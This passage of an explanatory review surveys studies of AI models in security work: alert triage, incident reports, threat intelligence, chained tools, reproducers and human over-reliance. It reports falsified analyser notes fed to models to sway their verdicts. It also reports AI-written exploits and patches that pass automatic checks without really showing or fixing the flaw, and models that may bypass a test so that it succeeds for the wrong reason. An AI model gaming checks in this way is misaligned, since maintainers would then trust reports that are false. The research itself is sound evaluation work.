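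The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed a far larger share of attack alerts than the agent in *SIR-Bench* did. Most of the attack alerts in their test came from web scanning. For *SIR-Bench*, AWS carried out whole attacks and checked that they left evidence in logs the agent could search. An agent's miss rate in one SOC therefore doesn't reliably predict its miss rate in another.

AWS compares its agent with experienced analysts, estimating that they catch 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of harmless alerts. Those estimates come from everyday work under time pressure, not from the same 794 cases, so they do not show that the agent is better. But for many alerts, the alternative to using the agent is no investigation. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

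### From a correct verdict to a complete investigation

Recognising an attack is much easier than working out everything the attacker did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none of the real alerts among the 100 from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* discussed earlier. The same paper also tested models on 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions in total about evidence such as recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory and malicious files. Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions in each investigation, but it got every answer right in only eight of the 25, and GPT-5 did so in five.

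Each investigation had about nine questions, and some answers depended on earlier ones. If a model failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, for example, it could not answer later questions about what the PDF did.

The newer models made fewer errors, but those errors were harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 26 per cent of the questions and answered 19 per cent wrongly. GPT-5 gave up or ran out of turns on 4 per cent, but still answered 15 per cent wrongly. An analyst can see that a question is unanswered and investigate it, but may put a confident wrong answer straight into the report.

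The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers supplied the questions, which an investigator in a real incident has to think of. When they gave GPT-5 all the questions for an investigation at once instead of one at a time, its scores fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of evidence. Public solutions to the exercises may also have helped the models, although GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions from exercises published after its training data ended.

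In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without such questions. They attacked ten cloud servers, copied the disks and gave each copy to an agent, with alerts and scan results from a security product. The agent had to reconstruct the intrusion and write a repair plan. Security experts had defined 280 points to check, and three language models graded the reports against them.

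Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 23 models, averaging 72.4 per cent for detection and planning combined. No model found and dealt with everything on any of the ten servers. The agents reliably found problems that had raised an alert but often missed those that had not. They did especially badly on *persistence mechanisms*, the changes an attacker makes to get back in later, such as a scheduled task or an extra login key. Average detection was 59 per cent for these and 75 per cent for the main traces of the intrusion.

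Every model scored lower on the repair plan than on detection, by about 35 percentage points for GPT-5.5. The agents tended to recommend the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. Partial credit can make such a plan look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one remaining login key to get back in.

### One missing login

Suppose the hospital's SOC receives an alert at 14:05 UTC that a program on a reception computer is copying passwords from memory. An IT administrator had logged in to that computer earlier to repair a printer, so the attacker now has the administrator's password as well as the receptionist's. At 14:31 the attacker uses the administrator's password to log in to a file server that holds letters to patients.

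An AI agent starts investigating at 15:00 UTC and searches every server's logs for logins between 14:00 and 15:00. The file server records local time, five hours behind UTC, so the attacker's 14:31 login is listed as 09:31 and the search finds no logins there. The agent concludes that the attacker did not move beyond the reception computer. A person might have wondered why a busy file server had no logins for a whole hour.

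| Decision | Report without the login | Report with the login |
|---|---|---|
| Computers to isolate | The reception computer | The reception computer and the file server |
| Passwords to reset | The receptionist's | The receptionist's and the administrator's |
| Machines to examine | 1 | 61, if the administrator's account works on 60 servers |
| Patient letters | No sign of access | The attacker may have copied them |

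If the hospital follows the first report, the attacker keeps a working administrator password and access to the file server. A cautious responder would reset the administrator's password anyway, because the program could have copied the password of anyone who had logged in to the reception computer. But a new password would not remove a scheduled task the attacker had left on the file server.

The agent could also make the opposite mistake. If the 09:31 login was the administrator's and the agent attributed it to the attacker, the hospital might take the letters offline for no reason.

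Cyber Triage recommends automatically checking that every item an AI report mentions exists in the original data. This would catch an invented login but not one that the report left out, because the check only covers items in the report. To catch the omission, someone would need to see which logs the agent searched, what period it covered and what it found.

### Models in working SOCs

Hahn and colleagues' students built AI tools with the company's analysts. One tool drafted an analysis of what caused an incident, another helped write log searches, and a third looked for machines with missing monitoring. Analysts found the drafts more relevant after several rounds of changes but asked for guardrails on the output. A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. The researchers did not measure how often the tools were wrong.

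The fieldwork also showed that analysts often could not tell from the logs whether an alert was harmless. They had to ask employees whether they had carried out the suspicious activity, and replies could be slow because colleagues were busy or in other countries. In the meantime, an analyst might have to lock the account of someone who had done nothing wrong. An agent that doesn't have the employee's reply has to guess whether the alert is harmless or leave the question open.

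Analysts seem to have used language models mostly as aids. Hahn and colleagues cite a ten-month study by Singh and colleagues in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and log data, not to make final decisions. Nath, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in 892 Reddit posts from cybersecurity forums (*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, 2026, presented at the SOUPS security conference). People most often described using models to support their own decisions and rarely let them handle an incident alone. The researchers could not verify that the writers worked in a security operations center, and the posts end in September 2025, so practice may have changed since.

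Banstola and colleagues measured how long two of them, working as entry-level analysts at the university SOC, took to handle eight tickets both with and without their agent. They report an average time saving of about 40 per cent, but this apparently leaves out the one ticket that took longer with the agent. The average saving over all eight was 30 per cent.

The time saved depended heavily on which attempt came first. For the four tickets that the researchers first did by hand, the agent cut the total time by 56 per cent. For the four that they first did with the agent, it was only 4 per cent faster than working by hand, because they already knew the cases when they repeated them by hand. The true saving is probably somewhere in between, but eight tickets handled by the tool's own builders are too few for a firm estimate. The paper gives no error rate for the finished reports.

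### Attribution and threat intelligence

After an incident, organisations often want to know who attacked them and which other weaknesses that group exploits. They consult *threat intelligence*, which includes published reports on past attacks. A language model is an obvious tool for summarising these reports, but a report on one group may also mention other groups and older attacks, and the model can mix them up.

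*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 such reports. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas many earlier tests had used single sentences or paragraphs. The models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign (the group and the campaign's start date), the CVEs exploited and the attack methods. The table gives the range across the three models when they were given no worked examples.

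| Information | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| CVEs exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

About three in ten of the CVEs the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the CVEs the attackers had used. A team that set its patching priorities from such a summary would spend time on the wrong flaws and could leave a relevant one unpatched. Giving the models worked examples improved their results for CVEs but often made their other results worse.

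The models did much worse when they had to rely on what they learned in training. Given only a group's name and a description, they named the right country for 70 to 78 per cent of the groups but recalled at most 17 per cent of the CVEs that the groups had exploited. Incident reports that rely on the models' answers in this way could name the wrong country about a quarter of the time, even if the model has identified the group correctly.

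Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence in its answers from the probabilities it assigned to its words. For the CVEs it extracted from reports, this confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, so it was a poor guide to which answers a team should discard.

The paper also calls the models inconsistent, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers repeated the extraction ten times, average accuracy varied by no more than about three percentage points. The title is also broader than the evidence, since all three models date from 2024. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a team would have to test them on full-length reports to find out.

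### Why errors in reports last

During an investigation, an analyst who doubts a statement can check the logs. Executives, insurers and regulators usually see only the report, and the organisation may have deleted the logs by the time someone questions the report. In the example, the hospital's managers would decide they didn't need to warn patients, and its insurer would assess a claim for one computer. Neither would have a reason to ask about the file server. Other defenders may also copy incorrect addresses and file names from a published report into their own detection rules.

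There may be no second account of an incident to compare with the first. At the company where the students worked, a severe incident led to a root-cause analysis, in which several teams had a strict time limit to agree on what had happened. Staff rarely wrote formal reports of these analyses except after severe or escalated incidents.

A summary can introduce errors even when the investigation was sound. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Analysts working with the model could produce more readable and consistent summaries with less effort.

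None of these field studies tracked whether finished incident reports were later corrected, so they cannot show how often that happens. The reviewer did correct the university agent's report on the supposed SQL injection, but that report was still a draft.

Old reports can also mislead AI tools. Banstola and colleagues plan to let their agent learn from past tickets, which could save it from repeating searches. But if the hospital's agent did this, it would read that the attacker had never left the reception computer and might treat the next strange login from the administrator's account as harmless.

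## Checking one tool's findings with another

When a team uses one tool to check another's findings, the second tool can repeat the first's error within seconds, just as an agent that learns from a mistaken incident report repeats an error made months earlier. Suppose a static analyser wrongly reports that every caller of the image library's comment function limits comments to 255 bytes. A language model that reads this report may conclude that the overflow can't happen. The maintainer then sees two results indicating that the function is safe, although only the analyser looked for the limit.

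### How an error passes between tools

The order of the tools limits what the second one can correct. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a scanner tests a web application, and a language model then sorts the scanner's findings into real and false. The combination can never find more flaws than the scanner alone, because the model receives only what the scanner reported.

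When more tools are chained together, an early error has more chances to be mistaken for fact. In Gezgin and colleagues' exploit-writing system, a language model first guesses which functions in a Java project are dangerous. CodeQL then looks for paths from outside data to those functions, and an agent writes an exploit for one of the paths. The system accepts an exploit if it runs without errors, prints a success message and reaches the end of the path. For a SQL injection flaw in JeecgBoot, one path ended at a line that only writes a warning to a log. An input can reach that line without changing any database query, so an exploit could pass the check without demonstrating SQL injection.

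### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao measured what happens when a model receives false notes from another tool. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable version and its patched version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. They built an analyser that wrote notes on each function, listing its risky operations, the checks that protected them and any check that seemed to be missing. They then falsified some of these notes.

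A false assurance was a note to the model that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. One such note described a check on line 12, where the code only returned −1. A false alarm was a note that a patched function lacked a check it actually had.

Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so that the main difference was whether the notes were true. Comparing false notes with no notes would have mixed two effects, because even a false note may help by drawing attention to the right line. The table shows the share of functions that the first four configurations judged correctly.

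| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes → false assurances | Patched functions: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The drop for deepseek-v4-pro could be due to chance, because it is based on 29 functions. But the researchers then wrote down their prediction that false assurances would sway verdicts more than false alarms, and tested it on seven new models. The prediction held on average and for six of the seven. False assurances significantly lowered detection by 13 to 19 points for four of the new models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

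The models' answers suggest that this happens because a model told that a check is missing looks for it, and in a patched function usually finds it, while a model told that the check is present often moves on without looking. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80 per cent of the false alarms but only about 28 per cent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify individual claims, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so it could recognise most false assurances but often had not looked. Some of the gap probably remains because confirming that a check is absent is harder than finding one that exists.

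The effect varies between models and code samples. On the first set of functions, qwen-plus contradicted assurances more often than alarms and seemed unaffected by assurances, but on a later set, false assurances lowered its detection rate by 11 percentage points.

All the functions were short and the models saw each one in isolation, so anyone could refute a false note by reading the function. A mistaken guarantee about code in another file would be harder to catch. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so its percentages may not apply to the tools many teams use. Still, the results are a reason for teams to worry most about an analyser's statements that something is safe. Passing on the notes also had little benefit in this test, since giving two of the models every true note raised their accuracy by only about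 two points, which could be chance.

### Verifying each claim separately

To make the model less trusting of the notes, Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, and accuracy under false assurances rose by 18 points. On new functions the gain was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Printing the cited line beside the note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

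Moving the check into a separate call worked better. The model receives the function and a list of claims, and must quote the line that decides each claim and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The main review then receives the refuted claims under a warning that the code contradicts them. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without lowering it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not significant, and the detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points, which may also be due to chance.

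In an earlier round of tests, removing the refuted claims without showing them gave only about half the benefit of showing them. The method doubles the number of model calls, and it can settle only claims that the model can confirm or refute from the code it is given.

Separate verification can also reject true warnings. When deepseek-chat reviewed the analyser's true statements that a check was missing, it wrongly rejected 45 per cent of them. A team that deleted every rejected warning would discard warnings about real problems, as the filters for scanner alerts did.

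Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured this loss on a larger scale in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They had 24 model configurations search a production codebase and then recheck their own findings in a separate session. The models rejected 1,232 findings, and a later review judged 680 to be real. Many of those 680 were duplicates of findings the model had kept. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, about one in ten. These counts seem to include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

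Rechecking still removes many false findings. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested an AI agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable practice systems, with and without a model that verifies its findings. Median precision was 47 per cent with verification and 35 per cent without it. The full system kept 93.8 per cent of the true findings, but the actual rate could plausibly have been as low as 87.5 per cent, so the study missed its target of showing that at least 90 per cent survived. Another model judged which findings were true, so these figures may also contain its errors.

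Fixed rules can do part of the checking. Hu and colleagues built a checker that breaks a model's explanation into steps. For a reported use-after-free, for example, the checker requires a step that releases the memory and a later one that uses it. It identifies the claim that fails, so a person doesn't have to reread the whole explanation. But its rules fully cover only explicit calls to known memory functions, and it uses a language model for harder questions, such as whether two names refer to the same memory.

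*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) goes further and does not let the model decide whether to dismiss a warning. For each warning in code such as the Linux kernel, the model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious line. A conventional analyser then tries to prove that the error cannot happen in that program. The system dismisses the warning only if the proof succeeds and another check finds no sign that the small program leaves out a way to trigger the error. Otherwise, including when the analyser reaches no conclusion, it keeps the warning. This can justify a dismissal much better than a model's opinion, but the proof applies to the real software only if the small program represents it faithfully.

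### Repeating the same check

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a team can run it several times and look for agreement. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) did this with o4-mini and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. One method compared the verdicts from several runs. Another had the model read the reasoning from each run and choose the best-supported verdict.

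On three collections of test programs, models using these methods flagged at least 98 per cent of real bugs for repair or human attention and dismissed at least 94.8 per cent of false alarms. At those rates, about half the flags in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts would be real bugs. However, o4-mini could often identify disguised programs from one collection, Juliet, so it had probably seen them in training. The researchers therefore rely mainly on another collection, for which they had never published their answers.

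To test how often findings recur, Snyk, which sells a competing scanner, had five Claude configurations search ten small JavaScript applications five times each and compared the results with those of its own scanner (Snyk, 2026). Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

A team that kept only findings that appeared in all five runs would have dropped 139 of the unmatched findings and 24 of the matched ones. But an unmatched finding may still be real, because Snyk's scanner can miss flaws too. All 25 runs on one application reported a SQL injection in a function that only writes text to a log and never contacts a database. All 25 runs on another application reported a SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Snyk now considers probably real. Because the runs all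 agreed in both cases, their agreement could not show which report was true.

Disagreement is more useful because it signals that a person should check the finding. Defenders should not automatically dismiss a disputed finding, because real threats may produce less consistent answers than harmless files. In *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis, models repeated exactly the same verdict in 36.7 to 93.1 per cent of cases, depending on the setup. They were less consistent on malicious files than on harmless ones in 17 of 18 comparisons.

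### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistakes as the first, but the more often it does, the weaker the evidence from their agreement. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the first tool flags 140, of which 45 (32 per cent) are real. If a second model confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the 95 false alarms, 81 per cent of the alerts that both flag are real. If it instead wrongly confirms 60 per cent of the false alarms, only 42 per cent are real.

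Shared errors are common in other fields. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall, so choosing two strong models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. These questions were multiple-choice, which limits the number of possible wrong answers, so two models reading code may make the same error less often.

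*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) combined small, older models and found that requiring a consensus reduced false positives but missed more real flaws. One flaw in a Linux filesystem was missed because only two models recognised it and the rule required at least six. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce false positives. The multi-agent system in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) caught 82 of 100 vulnerable samples but had a false positive rate of 85 per cent, mainly because it could not tell vulnerable code from a patched version that differed by one check.

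A second model seems more useful for finding what the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors, many of them unrelated to security, in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original one.

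Galea Curmi and Wilde's results support the same conclusion for real flaws. Their 24 configurations, run twice each, found 265 distinct vulnerabilities in total, and the best configuration found 160. For 38 of the 265, only one model found the flaw. A team that used several models and accepted only findings reported by at least two would have discarded those 38.

### Running a reproducer

Several bug bounty programmes now require reproducers because running one tests a claim against the software itself. The table shows what a team can conclude from running a reproducer on a vulnerable copy and a fixed copy.

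| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs normally | The reproducer triggers something that the fix changed | Whether an attacker could supply this input and gain from it |
| Crashes | Crashes | Something still fails after the fix | Whether the reproducer is faulty, the fix is incomplete or there is another flaw |
| Runs normally | Runs normally | This attempt did not trigger the flaw | Whether another input or setup would |

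Chen counted exploits like those in the second row as failures, which was right for the OpenSSL exploit described earlier. But *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) points out that a crash after the fix can also mean that the fix was incomplete or that the agent has found a flaw the fix doesn't cover. Somebody has to find the cause of the crash before discarding the reproducer.

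A program that triggers a reported flaw, called a reproducer, is strong evidence of a real bug if the test prevents cheating. In Klieber and colleagues' study, a language model tried to write reproducers, and a validity check rejected every attempt aimed at a false alarm. *SmartPoC* (2025) tested reports about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Experts agreed with about 98 per cent of the flaws it confirmed by running code. But its developers warn that a model may redefine a key function or bypass the normal route through the program, so that the test succeeds for the wrong reason. A genuine crash also doesn't prove that the bug is a vulnerability, as with the configuration file that crashed curl.

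Failing to reproduce a flaw proves much less than succeeding. *VulnSAGE* (2026) compares two systems that judge scanner warnings. On 87 warnings from real software, one made 77 correct decisions and the other 75. The researchers tried to reproduce the flaws each system had called real, and succeeded with 25 of the first system's but only three of the second's, because the second had collected too little information about how to reach the faulty code. A team that dismissed every flaw it couldn't reproduce would have rejected many of the second system's correct findings.

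Many published flaws have no reproducer. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of the security advisories it sampled lacked proof that anyone could exploit the flaw. New findings also have no patched version to compare with yet.

### A contest that required executable proof

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built this kind of test into its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched for and repaired flaws in open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them planted for the contest.

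A system earned one or two points for finding a flaw, but only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that in challenges based on a code change, the flaw had to appear only after the change, which let the organisers compare two versions. A correct patch earned three to six points. A judgement on a static-analysis warning needed no executable proof but earned at most one point.

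The contest also penalised wrong submissions. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one team's system, gives the score for each challenge as the total points multiplied by an accuracy factor. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, one at 50 per cent lost 6 per cent of its points, and one at 40 per cent lost 13 per cent. These figures fit the formula 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. The penalty was mild enough to allow some guessing, but without it the team Theori would have scored 16.3 more points and finished second.

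Even with these rules, some teams' systems discarded valid proofs. One flaw in the Linux component systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran this input only once rejected it. Another flaw, an arithmetic overflow in the video decoder dav1d, showed up only with a particular *sanitizer*, a tool that stops a program when it detects a certain kind of error. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly.

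Executable proof also did not help teams show that a warning was false. The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis reports, five of which were invalid. Three teams called a report valid mainly when it matched an input that had triggered a flaw, and they had no way to label a report invalid. One of them, Team Atlanta, wrongly matched such inputs to two of the invalid reports. Two teams that used a language model to judge reports could reject them, but they judged only 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly.

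Automatic tests were least reliable for patches. Zhang and colleagues separately had two AI agents from 2025 repair the contest's flaws. The researchers kept the patches that compiled, stopped the reproducer from working and passed the project's tests. Experts then found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong. Some blocked the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges. If a patch only blocks the crash, a maintainer may see that the reproducer no longer works and close the report while the flaw is still there.

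## What studies show about people who receive wrong AI advice

Researchers know much more about how often AI models make mistakes in security work than about how often people catch those mistakes. Much of the evidence on people comes from small experiments with older models, and few of the participants were working security analysts. Interviews with SOC staff are more recent, but they record experiences and opinions, not error rates.

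### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. In their multi-field review, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that whether people rely on a tool depends on their wish to save time or reduce workload as well as their trust in it. Studies of AI advice therefore measure several things, and a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another.

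Suppose an analyst has to label 100 alerts as attacks or harmless, and an AI tool gives correct advice on 80 of them and wrong advice on 20. The table compares the analyst's results without the tool and with two ways of using it. The numbers are invented.

| | Without the tool | Usually accepts its advice | Often rejects its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 80 alerts the tool gets right | 60 | 76 | 56 |
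| Right answers on the 20 alerts the tool gets wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Right answers in total | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| Times the analyst overrides the tool | – | 8 | 30 |

If the analyst usually accepts the AI's advice, average accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but accuracy when the AI is wrong falls from 50 to 20 per cent because the analyst repeats most of its mistakes. The tool is still worth using if all errors are equally serious. However, if its 20 errors in 100 alerts are all attacks that it called harmless, the analyst catches four of them instead of ten, and 16 more right answers on the other alerts may not make up for the six extra missed attacks.

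*Willingness to override* is how often people reject the advice, and a higher rate is not always better. The analyst who overrides the tool 30 times does slightly better on the cases it gets wrong than the analyst who overrides it eight times. But 24 of those 30 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, and this analyst would have done better without the tool. *Stated trust* is what people say about the tool in a questionnaire or interview, and readers cannot infer it from the table.

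People's accuracy when the AI is wrong is the most direct measure of over-reliance, but it becomes harder to estimate as models improve. If the tool were right 98% of the time, an analyst reviewing 100 alerts would see only about two errors. Researchers can solve this by planting wrong advice, but several of the main experiments relied on mistakes the models happened to make.

### Emails and network traffic

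*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model helps non-experts with two security tasks. In one, 34 people from varied backgrounds each judged whether six emails were phishing, three alone and three with help from Llama 2, a small model from 2023. In the other, 24 cybersecurity students and researchers, none of whom worked as a security analyst, looked for intrusions in four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with GPT-4.

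| | Emails, alone | Emails, with AI | Traffic, alone | Traffic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73% | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Recall | 91% | 94% | 59% | 75% |

People did better with AI on every measure in the table. Some of the gain on network traffic may have come from practice, because everyone did that task alone first. The researchers randomized the order for the email task.

Across both tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after the model gave the right one, and gave up 8 right answers after it gave a wrong one. Average accuracy could therefore rise even though some people followed bad advice.

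These counts do not give people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, because the paper does not report how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. For network traffic, this can be roughly estimated. GPT-4 was wrong in 13 per cent of its responses, or about six if it gave one response for each of the 48 judgements. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one five times, so on that assumption they almost never resisted its wrong advice. Six cases are far too few to establish a rate, but this result is very different from what the averages suggest.

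Participants' stated trust in the AI would not have revealed that they gave up right answers more often in the traffic task than in the email task. In the email task, 58 per cent reported high trust in the AI's suggestions, and in the traffic task 55 per cent reported high or complete trust. They gave up a right answer in five of 48 traffic judgements and three of 102 email judgements. This difference could be due to chance, but the results do not support using a trust questionnaire instead of observing what people do.

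*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model. The tasks covered topics from a professional certification exam and included recognising phishing, ranking passwords and choosing a response to suspicious log entries.

The students with AI generally did better on the easy and medium tasks but had more trouble with one hard question, where several chose the wrong defence. The paper also reports that 88 per cent of the students with AI answered correctly on one harmless email, compared with 18 per cent of those without it. It is unclear how much weight to give that gap, because the same paragraph puts the unaided group's accuracy at between 64 and 100 per cent on every question.

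The students who used AI also gave more similar answers, which helps when the model is right. When it is wrong, colleagues who all consulted it may make the same mistake, and a second opinion from one of them would then do little to catch it.

The study by Pekaric and colleagues does not establish its conclusion that AI can increase automation bias, especially in people with low psychological resilience (the ability to recover from stress). The researchers did not deliberately give students wrong advice or count how often they followed it. Their evidence on resilience is that questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with accuracy in the group with AI (0.86) than in the other group (0.49). But the ten students with AI had very similar resilience scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the result depends on differences of a point or two between a few people.

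### What code reviewers overlook

An AI review can mislead people through what it leaves out, even if every comment in it is correct. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 participants, 28 of them professional developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, which participants reviewed under three conditions: with no AI review, starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or starting from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. The study compared 24 reviews from each condition.

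| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Time taken, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems but did not find more of the planted ones. The additional problems were mostly less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the other problems ChatGPT raised an average of 1.6. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

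ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted problems on average, so the reviewers can't have added many. If they kept all of those, they found only about 14 per cent of the planted problems that ChatGPT had missed. If they kept 89 per cent, the average share of all ChatGPT's points that they kept, they found about 22 per cent of the ones it missed. Reviewers without AI found half of all the planted problems.

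This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians. The problems ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, just as the cancers that software missed in the mammography experiment were harder for doctors to find. But at least one of the problems was serious, and a developer should have been able to find it. A program meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8 instead.

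The reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review may have found so little else because they mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out. Their comments covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviewers without AI, who also varied more in which lines they chose. Several people who start from the same AI review may therefore all overlook the same part of a program.

The 89 per cent acceptance rate does not measure over-reliance, because many of ChatGPT's points were correct but minor, and keeping a correct point is not a mistake. Tufano and colleagues did not report how many false comments the reviewers accepted. Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated code, concerned maintainability rather than security. The experiment is good evidence that an AI review directs reviewers' attention, but it gives no rate for missed vulnerabilities.

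Developers may nevertheless prefer to see the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two tools, one that reviewed the code at the start and one that answered questions on request. Overall, they preferred the tool that reviewed the code at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference does not show which tool helped them find more problems.

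### An invented buffer overflow

Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 self-described experts and 24 novices, who each analysed two programs, one with a language model and one without. Participants chose from several models, with GPT-4o as the default. They had to explain how someone could read a protected file, and the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

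With AI, novices gained 0.07 points per minute instead of 0.04, which brought them close to the experts. The experts' rate hardly changed. A rate per minute also rises when people finish sooner, so this result does not necessarily mean novices understood more by the end.

The researchers found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 explanations, ten written with AI and ten without. AI therefore did not increase the number of explanations with errors, but it introduced a type of error that people working alone did not make. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow that the model had suggested when asked to look for vulnerabilities.

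Each of the three spent more than twice the average time on the function where the model had reported the overflow. They did not simply copy the model's answer, but even with the extra time, they did not reject it.

Participants who used the vulnerability search more often tended to have lower scores. The search may have misled them, but people who were already stuck may have used it more. Other participants recognised false suggestions, including one expert who rejected a reported use-after-free. Basque and colleagues do not report how many false suggestions the model made, so readers cannot calculate how often participants overrode them.

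### What SOC staff worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in or run SOCs at 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or security chiefs, and three test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average.

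The researchers asked participants to rate five risks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination (false or invented output). Participants feared that an analyst would believe a model that wrongly dismissed an attack. One security chief described the change in priorities as going from "chasing ghosts" (false alarms) to "missed attacks".

A hallucination usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, and over-reliance does harm only if the model is wrong, so this ranking does not mean that human error does more damage than model error. One engineer said that over-reliance would not matter if models never made mistakes. The researchers also chose the five risks themselves, and acknowledge that presenting these risks may have made them seem more important.

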